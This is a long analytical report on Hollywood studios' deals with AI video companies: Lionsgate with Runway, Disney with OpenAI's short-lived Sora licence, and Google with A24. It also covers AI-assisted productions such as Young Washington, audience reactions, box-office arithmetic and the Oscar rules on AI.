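In the summer of 2025, Burns told *New York* magazine's Vulture that he could have AI remake one of Lionsgate's action franchises as a PG-13 anime. "Three hours later, I'll have the movie," he said. TheWrap took the franchise to be *John Wick*.

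The idea had some technical basis, since Runway's Gen-3 could already redraw existing video in a new style while following the original shapes and movements. It was also cheap, as generating two hours of video once would have cost about $1,700 at the highest rate Runway charged outside developers in September 2024 ($1.20 for five seconds).

A two-hour action film can easily have more than a thousand shots, and the hero has to be drawn the same way in all of them. The *John Wick* films are rated R for violence, so a PG-13 version would need different fights as well as a different style. Keanu Reeves's voice would still be on the soundtrack. Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor at Cardozo, told TheWrap that a film made from a simple prompt would have a "Swiss cheese copyright", with no protection for the parts that software created. Gizmodo noted that the promised anime had not appeared.

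Two people familiar with the partnership told TheWrap that one custom model could not handle projects of that size. They did not blame Runway's technology. Film-makers increasingly combine several models because one may be good at faces and another at crowds, but Lionsgate had given its library only to Runway.

A Lionsgate spokesman replied that the company was pursuing AI on "several fronts as planned" and that its agreement with Runway was not exclusive. He said it intended to use tools from Runway and other companies before and after filming on multiple projects, which he did not name. Runway did not respond. The spokesman's reply does not contradict what the anonymous sources said about the library. "As planned" is fair if it refers to the 2024 announcement, which was mostly about storyboards and effects, but Burns had promised far more in his interview.

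### A stake that Lionsgate did not pay for in cash

The second agreement came on 11 June 2026. Besides the equity stake, it covers a programme to develop new stories and characters, and a slate of joint projects, starting with an episodic series of shorts based on Lionsgate franchises (Runway, 2026). In their joint announcement, the companies call the arrangement a "preferred partnership" and do not mention the custom model.

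Lionsgate said that the stake was not a cash transaction, according to the intellectual-property association IIPLA. Neither company explained what Runway received instead.

A studio can offer a start-up the use of its characters, as Lionsgate is doing in the joint series, or promise to buy software for several years. Suppliers sometimes reward a large customer with warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, so the customer profits if the supplier grows. A studio can also offer the time of its film-makers, who find faults that engineers miss, and its name, which helps the start-up win other clients. It could also hand over some of its own shares. TheFutureParty's *Lionsgate Takes Stake In Runway AI* seems to describe the deal that way, but the joint announcement mentions only shares in Runway.

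Runway probably most wants permission to train its general models on Lionsgate's library. Lionsgate has not announced that it has given this permission, and doing so would raise all the same questions about actors, songs and novels on a larger scale.

The news aggregator Particle News put Runway's valuation at roughly $5.3 billion, with Google and Nvidia among its backers, so even a 1 percent stake would be worth about $53 million. Sacra estimated that Runway's annualized revenue was $70 million in December 2024 and $90 million in June 2025. The valuation, which depends on rapid growth, is almost 60 times the later figure, although revenue had probably risen by 2026.

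Most of Runway's products have little to do with Hollywood studios. It sells subscriptions for $12 to $76 a month and larger packages to companies on annual contracts. Runway has also made deals with Lionsgate and the picture agency Getty Images for custom models, which Sacra's *Runway as AI Infrastructure Provider* describes as a second line of business. Lionsgate's experience suggests this business may be harder to expand than Sacra expected, at least among film studios.

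### What each side could gain or lose

The stake is partly insurance for Lionsgate, because shares in an AI video company ought to rise if AI video makes studios less valuable. Lionsgate's investors worry about AI's effect on its value. In July 2026, the activist investor Anson Funds wrote to the board that the share price had reacted badly to new video models such as Sora and Seedance (Goswami, 2026, *Lionsgate faces activist pressure to sell itself in ‘AI era’*).

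The stake in Runway only partly protects Lionsgate against advances in AI video, because Runway's competitors developed Sora and Seedance. A much better model from ByteDance could reduce the value of both Lionsgate and its stake, although Runway also earns money by selling access to Seedance. The stake would also be hard to sell quickly because Runway is a private company.

Lionsgate could also damage its own franchises. A bad AI-generated *Hunger Games* short would annoy an audience worth much more to the company than a small stake in a start-up, and it might annoy the actors and writers too. TheFutureParty asked whether people connected with the original films would share in the revenue from the new series, and the companies have not answered publicly.

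Runway can show what its software does with familiar characters. It kept its cash, but its existing shareholders own slightly less of the company. Other studios might hesitate to send unreleased scenes to a business that Lionsgate partly owns, though this should matter little if the stake is small. The companies have not said who will own the new characters they develop together. Those rights could become the most valuable part of the deal if one of the characters succeeds.

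### Who runs AI at Lionsgate

Lionsgate appointed Kathleen Grace as its first Chief AI Officer in February 2026, according to C21media's *Lionsgate acquires Runway equity stake to co-develop AI-driven episodic series*. The partnership with Runway is part of a wider strategy that she leads with an AI Steering Committee. In June, the companies did not list the committee's members or describe its powers. Such a committee can be useful to a studio because contracts, footage security and union rules usually fall to different departments, and all three have to be checked if a director asks to use generated backgrounds.

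Lionsgate calls itself the first Hollywood studio to hire a Chief AI Officer and the first to build "an infrastructure" for its AI strategy. In June, Lionsgate and Runway said that a growing number of film-makers had used Runway's tools, from storyboards to final frames, but they named no film or series and gave no number of shots, so it is hard to tell what the infrastructure has produced. Netflix, by contrast, has named some of the titles that used generative AI and given a figure for one of them.

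### A creative resource and a way to cut costs

In the June announcement, Valenzuela said that serious studios do not treat AI as a cost-cutting tool and added, "Lionsgate gets that." Burns spoke in the same announcement about expanding what film-makers could do.

Lionsgate's executives have emphasised cost savings when speaking to investors and the financial press. In 2024 Burns welcomed Runway's help with "capital efficient content creation", and a Lionsgate executive told *The Wall Street Journal* that the custom model could save "millions and millions of dollars". Burns later raised the estimate to "tens and tens of millions of dollars a year" in production costs, according to TheFutureParty.

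On the August 2026 call, eight weeks after Valenzuela's statement, chief executive Jon Feltheimer said AI was creating opportunities to "reduce cost, enhance revenue, and accelerate the production process". A Morgan Stanley analyst then asked how Lionsgate was using AI and what savings it expected. Burns answered that AI could increase revenue and lower costs in production and daily operations. He said Lionsgate had to use the tools responsibly and in partnership with creative talent, but gave no examples or figures.

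So Valenzuela was wrong about Lionsgate, or at least described only half of its thinking. The savings would matter a great deal to the company. If "tens and tens of millions" means about $50 million a year, then at the pace of the April to June quarter the savings would equal less than 2 percent of annual revenue but almost half of annual operating income, which was only $26 million that quarter.

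### What investors think the library is worth

Lionsgate has depended heavily on the value of its films and series since it separated from the television company Starz in May 2025 (MarketBeat, 2026). Anson wants the company to redefine itself for the AI era or put itself up for sale. It argues that AI should make Lionsgate more valuable, because the company could license its library to AI companies, but that Lionsgate has failed to explain this to shareholders. As a shareholder, Anson would profit if others agreed. Lionsgate's shares had also risen 36 percent in 2026 by the time Goswami reported on Anson's letter, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is hurting the company.

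*Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* (Dina, 2026) cited Disney's agreement with OpenAI as proof that a studio's characters are worth money in generative video. The agreement is weak evidence for this, because Disney was the one investing money and the agreement had already collapsed.

The library's revenue without AI is better documented. The library brought in $987 million in the year to June 2026, and the biggest contributor in the final quarter of that period was *Dirty Dancing*, which is almost 40 years old. Sacra's estimate of Runway's entire revenue in mid-2025 was less than a tenth of that total. A start-up of Runway's size cannot pay enough to change Lionsgate's finances, which may be one reason it offered shares. Google could pay far more, but it would face the same questions about who holds the rights.

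Lionsgate's next results, on 5 November 2026, were good, though software had little to do with them. Revenue rose 41 percent to $668 million, which Fuster (2026), in *Lionsgate Revenue Rises 41% to $668 Million*, attributed to *Michael*, the library and more television episodes. Talk of a sale continued. *Lionsgate Vice Chair Michael Burns on Sale Chatter* (Manfredi, 2026) quotes Burns telling a Wells Fargo conference on 7 December that Lionsgate liked its position "from a standpoint of scarcity". A buyer might have its own AI suppliers and less interest in Runway.

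### The series that has not appeared

The short-form series had apparently not come out by early December 2026. Chitwood noted in June that the companies had not given a timetable or named the franchises. TheFutureParty guessed that the first show would help promote the new *Hunger Games* film, which Lionsgate had scheduled for the last three months of 2026.

Choosing a franchise is difficult because Lionsgate's most famous ones depend on real actors. Disney kept actors' faces out of its licence to OpenAI partly to avoid arguments over payment, according to TheFutureParty. Lionsgate could do something similar with the horror series *Saw*, whose best-known face is a puppet's. It could also invent new characters for a familiar setting, such as that of *John Wick*, though many fans would presumably prefer to see the original character.

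Another AI series with the Lionsgate name, *Eklavya*, is due in 2027. The Indian streaming service Lionsgate Play announced the eight-part drama about a self-taught archer from the *Mahabharata* in November 2026. Its lead is Yug R.Ai, a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated character that is not a copy of a real actor. Google Cloud is supplying the AI. According to Фильм Про's *Lionsgate Play взяла ИИ-актёра на главную роль в сериале*, the service wants to build a pool of such performers and use them in other programmes.

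## Filming actors in AI-generated settings, and how audiences respond

On 16 April 2026 Luma and the production company Wonder Project launched Innovative Dreams, which films actors inside settings that AI generates during the shoot. Its first project was the three-part series *The Old Stories: Moses*. The director Jon Erwin and the former Netflix executive Kelly Merryman Hoogstraten run Wonder Project, which serves religious and family audiences. Erwin made most of the cinema film *Young Washington* by ordinary means, although AFP also attributed it to Innovative Dreams' method.

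AFP called Innovative Dreams a joint venture. In the launch statement, Luma (2026) described it as a standalone business within Wonder Project's studio division, with Erwin as chief executive, and did not give Luma's share. Innovative Dreams has a stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles, and sells its services to other studios. Amazon's cloud division backs it, supplies the computing and has invested in Luma. Amazon MGM Studios was also a partner on *Moses*, which Prime Video streams. The first commission is therefore weak evidence of demand from other studios.

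### Green screens, LED walls and generated worlds

With a green screen, actors perform in front of an evenly lit green cloth. Software later makes the green transparent, and artists put another background behind the actor. Where the software fails, often around hair, they trace the actor's outline frame by frame, a slow job called rotoscoping. Studios sent much of this work to India and other countries with lower wages, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Other artists build the background on computers and make it move with the camera. All this happens after filming, so an actor may have to look terrified of a wave without being able to see it.

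For an LED-wall stage, artists build the digital setting before filming, and a huge screen shows it behind the actors while they perform, as on Disney's series *The Mandalorian* in 2019. Sensors track the camera, and software redraws the picture so that near objects shift more than distant ones, as they would outdoors. The screen also lights the actors' faces to match the setting. The camera records the actors and setting together, which avoids most of the work of cutting actors out of their background. But artists need months to design the setting, and a director who dislikes it on the day of filming cannot easily replace it.

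Innovative Dreams still uses the wall but creates the pictures on it with AI. Erwin said his team can create a setting in three or four days, compared with ten weeks before, and can generate parts of it while the cameras are running. After each take, editors and AI artists on the stage floor alter the footage and show the cast and director a nearly finished scene within minutes.

In BusinessGhana's *Luma launches AI powered production studio with faith focused Wonder Project*, Erwin compares the process to combining *The Mandalorian* with the performance capture of *Avatar*. Actors on *Avatar* wore suits with markers that let computers copy their movements onto digital bodies. Erwin's actors wear costumes instead. Luma did not explain in its statement how its software tracks the actors, but the software could replace the background in ordinary footage, as Netflix's InterPositive does after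 filming.

| Step | Green screen | LED wall | Innovative Dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filming | Crew builds the part of the set that actors touch | Artists also build a digital setting, often over months | AI artists generate a setting in days |
| During a take | Actors see green cloth | Actors see the setting | Actors see a generated setting, plus simple props |
| Minutes later | Director sees actors against green or a rough background | Director sees actors in the setting | Director sees a nearly finished scene |
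| Changing the setting | Possible until the effects are finished | Difficult once filming starts | Possible during the shoot and afterwards |
| After filming | Months of cutting out and combining images | Repairs and additions | Corrections, including errors the model made |

### How Erwin made "Moses"

Erwin had the idea for *Moses* over Christmas, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the series before the end of the month. Ben Kingsley, who plays Moses, had only a short gap before his next job, so Erwin shot all three episodes in a week on a Los Angeles soundstage, with a crew of 100. A quick preview is most useful on a schedule like this, because Kingsley would be on another continent a month later.

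For the parting of the Red Sea, the team wrote prompts for models from Luma and the Chinese company Kling. They tried 18 versions, discarded the failures and had the water footage in less than an hour. A 360-degree wall then displayed a tidal wave for Kingsley to react to. For Pharaoh's palace, the crew used cardboard boxes as columns, and AI covered them with carvings. The boxes probably helped the model as well as the actors, because they cast shadows where real columns would. The set had room for 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more people.

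Erwin told the Miami Herald that he would not let AI replace an actor, and that actors' faces are "always real" because they are so intricate. But he used AI to make Kingsley look younger in some scenes, which means altering his face in every frame of those scenes. Erwin presumably meant that the expressions were Kingsley's own.

### The work it removes and the work it adds

A production that uses this method does not have to build a whole palace, fly a crew to a desert or dress hundreds of extras. It needs fewer artists to model buildings by hand and much less rotoscoping, and it may need fewer reshoots.

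Some of this work remains in another form. Somebody has to write the prompts and look through 18 generated seas to find a good one. Editors and AI artists used to start after the shoot, but now they work beside the actors, and delays are expensive because everybody has to wait. They also have to check that a carved column looks the same from the next angle, because a model can easily change the carvings between shots. The director has the demanding task of judging the effects on the same day as the acting.

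Erwin said these methods are three to five times faster and cost less than 30 percent as much. He would not disclose the budget of *Moses*, and when the newspaper asked about the extras it had displaced, he said the series "would have never been made otherwise". If so, there is no conventionally made version to compare it with.

Costs from Erwin's earlier series *House of David* are the closest thing to a check on his figure. The series had about 70 AI-generated scenes in its first season and 400 AI shots in its second. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, said each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had expected $12 million to $15 million. Five million dollars is 33 to 42 percent of those sums, so the episodes would have to have cost $4.5 million or less to fit Erwin's figure. The higher numbers were also only estimates, since nobody had made the series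 on that budget. The team used 30 tools, some of them traditional, and shot part of the season in Greece, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

### What AI did in "Young Washington"

*Young Washington* follows the future president through the French and Indian War. In its July article, carried by The Standard, AFP called it the first feature film built on Innovative Dreams' approach. This is unlikely because filming began in Ireland and Virginia in late August 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Young Washington*, more than seven months before the venture launched. In its statement, Luma mentioned the film only as one of Kingsley's forthcoming credits.

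Erwin described a far more conventional production in a Variety interview that Hiru News republished. His rule was to do everything possible for real and then use AI to enlarge it. About 100 shots contain some AI work, probably less than a tenth of the total.

The best example is a scene in which Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. Erwin thought a real river was too dangerous even for stunt doubles, so the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland and filmed the actors in it on a raft, surrounded by artificial ice. They used this footage for the close-ups, and AI tools extended the pool into a large river for the wider shots. This was sensible because faces are tiny in a wide shot, so the model had almost no acting to imitate. With a green screen, artists would have had to simulate the river on a computer, and water is among the hardest things to simulate. An LED wall could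 have shown a river behind the raft, but the actors would still have needed a pool.

AI also helped to show rented cannons firing and made some of the establishing shots, the wide views that show where a scene takes place. Erwin had failed to film a shot of British soldiers during the main shoot, so he filmed two Wonder Project employees in their street clothes and used AI to add uniforms and horses. Normally, the production would have hired riders and costumes for another day. Erwin said he created large crowds by copying real extras with traditional effects.

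None of this required actors to perform inside a generated world, nor did it require a preview minutes after the take. So *Young Washington* is better evidence about adding AI to a film shot on location than about filming actors in AI-generated settings.

Complaints began before the film's release on 3 July. *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (Tan, 2026) reported that the historian Alexander Burns suspected AI in early clips of a battle because of the lighting and the soldiers' equipment, including a left-handed musket. The critic Robert Kojder wrote of "unmistakable, hideous generative AI". Another critic, Brian Orndorf, was less certain and complained of poor computer effects that sometimes looked like AI. One man who had attended a mystery preview posted a picture of the credits, which listed an AI producer and four AI artists, and told people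 not to see the film.

Erwin replied that some critics had blamed AI for ordinary visual effects. He said people "might not like it", but film-makers had worked that way for three decades. He did not publish a list of which shots used AI, so nobody outside the production can check his claim. He could well be right, though, since bad computer effects and bad AI footage can look much alike, and historical errors such as a soldier carrying the wrong musket can also come from the costume department.

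Reviews were lukewarm overall, and the film scored 63 percent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes at its release. Not all of the criticism concerned AI. Bibbiani's headline complaint in *‘Young Washington’ Review* (2026) was that a generic film spoiled its own ending by asking the audience for money during the credits.

### A gross of $47 million

*Young Washington* has taken $47 million in American and Canadian cinemas, the most of any 2026 release from its distributor, Angel Studios, according to *Angel Studios (NYSE: ANGX) cuts net loss to $5.2 million* (Bannon, 2026). AFP said in July that $40 million was double the production budget, which implies a budget of about $20 million. The film has therefore taken more than twice its budget, which sounds very profitable.

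However, cinemas usually keep about half the price of a ticket, which would leave Angel with roughly $23.5 million. Angel's accounts support an estimate in this range. It earned $29.0 million from cinemas in the three months to September, including income from two other films, *Brink of War* and *Runner*, so it received at most 62 percent of the $47 million. After the $20 million budget, the estimated $23.5 million would leave $3.5 million for advertising and everything else.

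Advertising can easily cost more than that. In the third quarter of 2025, Angel spent $16.7 million promoting its cinema releases, as it reported through Business Wire, and earned only $5.5 million from them. If the campaign for *Young Washington* cost $10 million, the film's run in North American cinemas lost about $6.5 million, shared in some way between Angel and the film-makers. In *Young Washington Box Office*, Mallik (2026) celebrated a gross 26 percent above the budget after less than a week, but by the same arithmetic, cinemas had returned only about $12.6 million by then.

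The film can still make money from foreign sales, home viewing and streaming. Angel also says the film brought in members for the Guild, its paid membership, which earned $115.6 million in the quarter, four times as much as the cinemas did. That benefit is hard to measure, and the Guild gained fewer members in the quarter when *Young Washington* came out (about 335,000) than in the quarter before (390,000).

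Even a clear profit would not show how much money AI saved. Suppose the 100 shots cost $2 million with AI and would have cost $5 million by older methods. The saving would be $3 million whether the film sold $47 million of tickets or none. Calculating the actual saving would require a conventional effects company's estimate for the same shots, and Erwin has not published one.

### Films with no actors at all

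*Dreams of Violets* premiered at the Tribeca festival in June 2026, as did *Young Washington*. It is a 74-minute, entirely AI-generated drama about five strangers hiding from soldiers during the January 2026 killings of protesters in Iran. Fountain 0, the company behind the film, said in *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* that the first-time film-makers Ash and Pooya Koosha made it in two months for less than $2,000. That is about one ten-thousandth of the budget of *Young Washington*, though it can hardly include ordinary wages for two people.

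Critics mostly disliked *Dreams of Violets*. Owen Gleiberman of Variety called it "mostly a bust" as a movie but thought more of it as a demonstration of AI, in a review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called it an insult both to film-makers and to the Iranians whose deaths it dramatises. TheWrap's reviewer was more sympathetic and found the reason for making the film more interesting than the method. That view has some merit, because no crew could safely have restaged a massacre in Tehran. But the subject also makes using AI more sensitive, since invented faces can seem disrespectful to the real victims.

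By July, Rotten Tomatoes had counted one review and no ratings from the public, so the film provides almost no evidence of whether audiences will pay for fully generated features. If it earned $6 a ticket after the cinema's share, about 330 ticket sales would cover its stated cost.

Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools, has made another AI feature, *Hell Grind*. In August it offered the public free access to the prompts behind such films, according to *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (Patton, 2026). A conventional studio would be unlikely to give away its production methods, but anyone who learns to make such films is a possible customer for Higgsfield. The film may be worth more to the company as advertising than for its ticket sales.

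In January 2026, Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup, and *Time* magazine released the first episodes of *On This Day… 1776*, a year-long series of short videos in which George Washington and Benjamin Franklin are photorealistic AI-generated avatars (Orland, 2026, *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea*). Erwin, by contrast, hired an actor to play Washington in his film, so audiences watch a human performance even when the river around him is artificial.

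### What viewers notice, and what they mind

People are poor at recognising good AI footage. In early 2026, Runway showed 1,043 people a mixture of real clips and clips from its Gen-4.5 model for a study called *The Turing Reel*. They identified about 57 percent correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent, and fewer than one in ten did reliably better than chance. They did better with clips of people than with clips of animals or buildings. Runway had an interest in the result, and its clips lasted a few seconds, whereas a feature gives an audience two hours to notice something odd. But viewers' greater difficulty with buildings supports Erwin's decision to film the actors and generate the scenery.

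*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants. People rated the same piece of creative writing about 6 percent lower on average when they were told that AI had helped to produce it. The researchers tried several ways of reducing this penalty, but none reliably worked. They studied only writing, so the penalty for a film could be quite different. Audiences might object less to an AI-generated river than to an AI-generated poem, and more to an AI-generated face.

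A 6 percent drop in ratings is also a much milder reaction than the anger online. Participants in an experiment are asked for their opinion, whereas the people who attacked *Young Washington* on social media, or A24 after Google's investment, chose to comment. Most cinema-goers are probably indifferent or mildly disapproving. About 44 million people watched *House of David*, which reached first place on Prime Video in the United States despite its use of AI, though many of them may not have known about it.

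Surveys suggest that viewers want to know when AI has made what they are watching. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text. Just over half had little or no confidence that they could tell. The question also covered news and social media, and people may well care less about AI in a film that nobody mistakes for real events.

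If audiences cannot tell that a film uses AI but rate it lower when they find out, producers have an incentive to hide it. Erwin talks openly about his methods and listed his AI artists in the credits, which became evidence against the film. Hiding the use of AI is also risky, because viewers who find out later may feel cheated, particularly by a documentary.

### The Oscar rules

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, does not ban generative AI. Under its rules since April 2025, AI tools neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination, but voters should consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". Much depends on each voter's judgment, and voters may know very little about how a film was made.

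In May 2026 the Academy added firmer rules for films competing at the March 2027 ceremony. An acting nomination now requires a credited role that a human demonstrably performed, with that person's consent. A screenplay must have a human author. The Academy can also ask film-makers how they used AI, but it has not required every film to disclose its AI use publicly.

The actors in *Young Washington* therefore remain eligible despite the generated river. The characters in *Dreams of Violets* could not win acting awards, but a generated film can still qualify in some other categories if it meets the usual conditions for release. Eligibility is harder to judge when software has changed a real performance. Adrien Brody won best actor in March 2025 for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to refine some of his Hungarian pronunciation. He would probably still qualify, because he gave the performance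 and AI adjusted only a few sounds. The rules do not define how much of a face or voice software may alter before the performance stops being the actor's.

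## Deals between studios and large technology companies

A large technology company can offer a studio far more money and users than a start-up like Runway can. But because film is a small part of its business, it can also drop a product that matters a great deal to its partner. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI closed the video service for which Disney had agreed to license its characters.

### What Disney and OpenAI agreed

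Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year character licence on 11 December 2025. Users of Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI videos, would be able to use more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars in their clips, along with the characters' costumes and vehicles. OpenAI also planned to offer them in ChatGPT's image generator (OpenAI, 2025). Disney would show some of the users' videos on its streaming service, Disney+. The companies expected the first videos in early 2026.

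The list covered only animated, masked and creature characters, and excluded every actor's face and voice. A user could have generated Darth Vader, whose mask hides the actor, but Luke Skywalker and Princess Leia only as cartoons or illustrations. Vader's voice could not have imitated James Earl Jones.

Disney also kept its films out of OpenAI's training data, according to the local radio station 92.9 The Wave. A model can still draw Mickey Mouse without them, because it can learn what he looks like from the many pictures of him on the internet or copy him from a reference image. OpenAI mostly needed permission to show the characters. It had first planned to allow copyrighted characters in Sora unless their owners objected, and began asking for consent only after Hollywood protested, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025).

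Disney accused Google of infringement in the same week that it licensed its characters to OpenAI. The two moves fit together, because a company that has licensed its characters to one AI developer can tell others that they should pay too.

### Who would have paid whom

Companies usually pay Disney to use its characters, but under its proposed deal with OpenAI, nearly all the cash would have gone from Disney to OpenAI. Disney planned to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and become a major customer, paying to build products with OpenAI's models and to give its employees ChatGPT.

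OpenAI would have paid for Disney's characters with warrants to buy more of its shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that there was no cash licensing fee. The companies did not publish the number of warrants or their price, so the value of the offer is unknown. Suppose the warrants had let Disney buy $500 million of shares at the December 2025 price. If the share price had doubled, Disney could have made $500 million. If it had fallen, the warrants would have been worthless and Disney would have received nothing for licensing its characters.

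This arrangement suited OpenAI, which was spending heavily on computing and could issue warrants without spending cash. Disney was betting that OpenAI would keep growing, partly with the help of Disney's characters. Investors had valued OpenAI at $500 billion that October, so $1 billion would have bought Disney about 0.2 percent of the company, far too little to influence a decision about whether to keep Sora open.

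The December announcement said that the companies still had to negotiate the definitive agreements and that these might need approval from Disney's board and others.

### Why it ended

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, 103 days after the agreement with Disney and about six months after the app's launch. According to AP (2026), Sora had gone viral the previous autumn and alarmed Hollywood. OpenAI was also dropping the version for outside developers, so Disney could not simply build its own app on the same model.

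Bloomberg described Sora's closure as part of an effort to simplify OpenAI's product range. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, also thought it was a business decision, because Sora had limited potential and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on productivity tools. This is plausible, since generating a video takes much more computing than generating a page of text, and people who make joke videos for friends will not usually pay much for them. There is no sign that a quarrel with Disney caused the closure.

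When OpenAI shut down Sora, Disney had not bought any shares in the company and no money had changed hands, so the $1 billion investment that many articles describe was only planned. The decision reportedly surprised Disney. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reported that the timing had surprised almost everyone, and that the decision seemed hurried even inside OpenAI.

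### The risk of relying on a partner's product

OpenAI closed Sora early enough that Disney lost only some months of work and a planned feature for Disney+. If OpenAI had closed it two years later, Disney might have had subscribers who were used to the feature and staff whose jobs depended on it.

A film production could suffer more from a similar closure. Suppose an effects team has used one company's model to make 40 shots of a dragon, and the company withdraws the model a month before the film is due. The team still has the 40 shots, but if the director wants the dragon to turn its head, another model will probably draw a slightly different dragon. Effects artists can often keep an old version of ordinary software running on their own computers until a film is finished, but they cannot do this with a model that runs only on its owner's computers.

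A studio can ask for long notice before a supplier withdraws a model, or for a copy that it may keep using. A start-up might agree to hand over a custom model, but OpenAI and Google are very unlikely to give a customer a copy of their best general models. Using several suppliers reduces the risk of losing access, but makes it harder to keep a creature such as a dragon looking the same from shot to shot. Netflix went furthest by buying InterPositive, but few studios could afford to buy the maker of every tool they use.

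Owning shares in a supplier gives a studio limited protection if the supplier drops a product. If Disney had completed its purchase of OpenAI shares, it would still have owned them after Sora ended, but it would have had no video service. The shares might even have risen if investors were glad to see OpenAI drop an expensive product.

Disney made its next big AI agreement in November with Adobe, which may be a safer partner because its main business is software for artists and designers. But even Adobe announced in February 2026 that it would discontinue its animation program, Animate. It reversed the decision within days, after animators protested.

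### What Google and A24 will do together

Google's partnership with A24 depends much less on any single product. The companies have committed to research, and Google's announcement described the partnership as a collaboration on several projects whose goals and technical results will change over time. *Google strikes AI partnership with A24* (Kay, 2026) reports that A24 gets access to Google DeepMind's research and computing infrastructure and will have an active part in what the laboratory builds. Google confirmed that it had invested in A24 but did not disclose the amount, which press reports put at $75 million.

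DeepMind had worked with individual film-makers before, but never with a whole studio in this way, as Howard (2026) noted in *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well*. Google had also been trying to improve AI's reputation in Hollywood. In 2025 it was working with film-makers including Michael Keaton and his son Sean Douglas on short films that were made without AI but portrayed it as less apocalyptic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025). Serious film-makers respect A24 more than almost any other American studio, so the association is probably worth something to Google even if the research produces nothing useful.

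Google's $75 million investment in A24 was trivial for Google. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* compared it with the $175 billion to $185 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. At that rate, Alphabet spends $75 million in less than four hours. The money is more useful to A24, which is preparing an adaptation of the video game *Elden Ring* with a budget reportedly well above $100 million, its largest so far. However, A24 was not in financial trouble, since its horror film *Backrooms* had just made about $300 million. Investors valued A24 at $3.5 billion in 2024, and at that valuation $75 million would buy about 2 percent of the company.

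### The reaction of A24's audience

The timing was awkward because earlier in June, Kane Parsons, who directed *Backrooms*, had said that he would probably make generative AI disappear forever if he could, and that using it defeated the purpose of film-making for him. Many A24 fans felt the same way. Dark Horizons' *A24 Responds To Its AI Deal Backlash* described an uproar on the A24 subreddit, and Howard quoted an artist who told the studio, "you don't need google money".

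The film-maker and actress Justine Bateman warned A24's directors to expect unwanted changes to their films. She cited the version of *The Wizard of Oz* shown at the Sphere, a huge domed venue in Las Vegas, for which Google's AI helped extend the 1939 picture. She complained, among other things, that company executives' faces appeared in a crowd. Her fear reflects artists' distrust of Google more than this agreement, since A24 has not given Google its library and neither company has announced any plan to alter existing films.

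Scott Belsky, who runs the studio's technology group, A24 Labs, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the new tools "won’t look anything like the prompted generation type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable. He was presumably referring to AI that generates pictures from typed descriptions. AI could also be used in film-making to find every take in which an actor looks towards the window, or to turn a director's rough sketch of a camera move into a plan for the crew.

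However, Futurism pointed out that Belsky's team of 20 was already developing a tool for AI-generated storyboards. Such a tool almost has to work from a description of the scene, even if the description comes from the script. Belsky's promise is believable if he meant only the pictures that audiences see in the cinema, but doubtful if he meant every tool that A24 and Google will make.

A24's spokeswoman, Sophia Shin, gave a different defence in TheWrap's *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash*, saying the studio would "rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines". Her argument has some merit, because DeepMind's engineers will build film tools with or without A24. But A24 has not said that it can stop Google from releasing a tool it dislikes. Google could also use what it learns from A24's directors to improve products for people who want to make films without a crew.

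Howard doubted that the protests would undo the deal, and by early December they had not. But A24 has more to lose from them than most studios because its name attracts audiences in a way that Universal's, for example, rarely does. A24 also sells clothes with its name on them.

### Google's approach to the largest studios

Around 1 September 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Google had been approaching Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery for licences to train its models on their libraries. According to the summary of the report in *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026), Google was willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but none of the three had agreed.

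Google had been trying to make deals with studios for more than two years. In May 2024, The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024) reported that Warner Bros. Discovery would consider licensing programmes from particular divisions, but not its whole library. Disney and Netflix refused to license their content but were interested in working with the technology companies in other ways. By December 2025, Disney had agreed to license its characters to OpenAI but still refused to allow training, so its position had changed less than the agreement suggested.

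A training licence and a character licence grant different rights. With a training licence, Google might train a model on every Pixar film and then block any request for Woody from *Toy Story*. The model would still have learned a good deal about timing, light and how cartoon faces move. OpenAI's character licence would have let users ask for Woody without allowing OpenAI to train its model on Pixar's films.

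A character licence is also much easier to end than a training licence. When it expires, the AI company can go back to blocking the character's name and rejecting pictures that resemble the character. The only dependable way to remove one studio's films from a trained model is to train a new model without them. A studio that sells a three-year training licence may therefore be granting a permanent one in effect, unless the contract requires the AI company to retire the model when the licence ends. Training on old films also raises questions about the rights to actors' performances, songs and novels, as Lionsgate found, and the union contracts of 2026 add further conditions.

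Google's offer seems to have included both kinds of permission. According to MediaPost, the *Los Angeles Times* put the price at around $40 million for the right to generate AI content from a single character.

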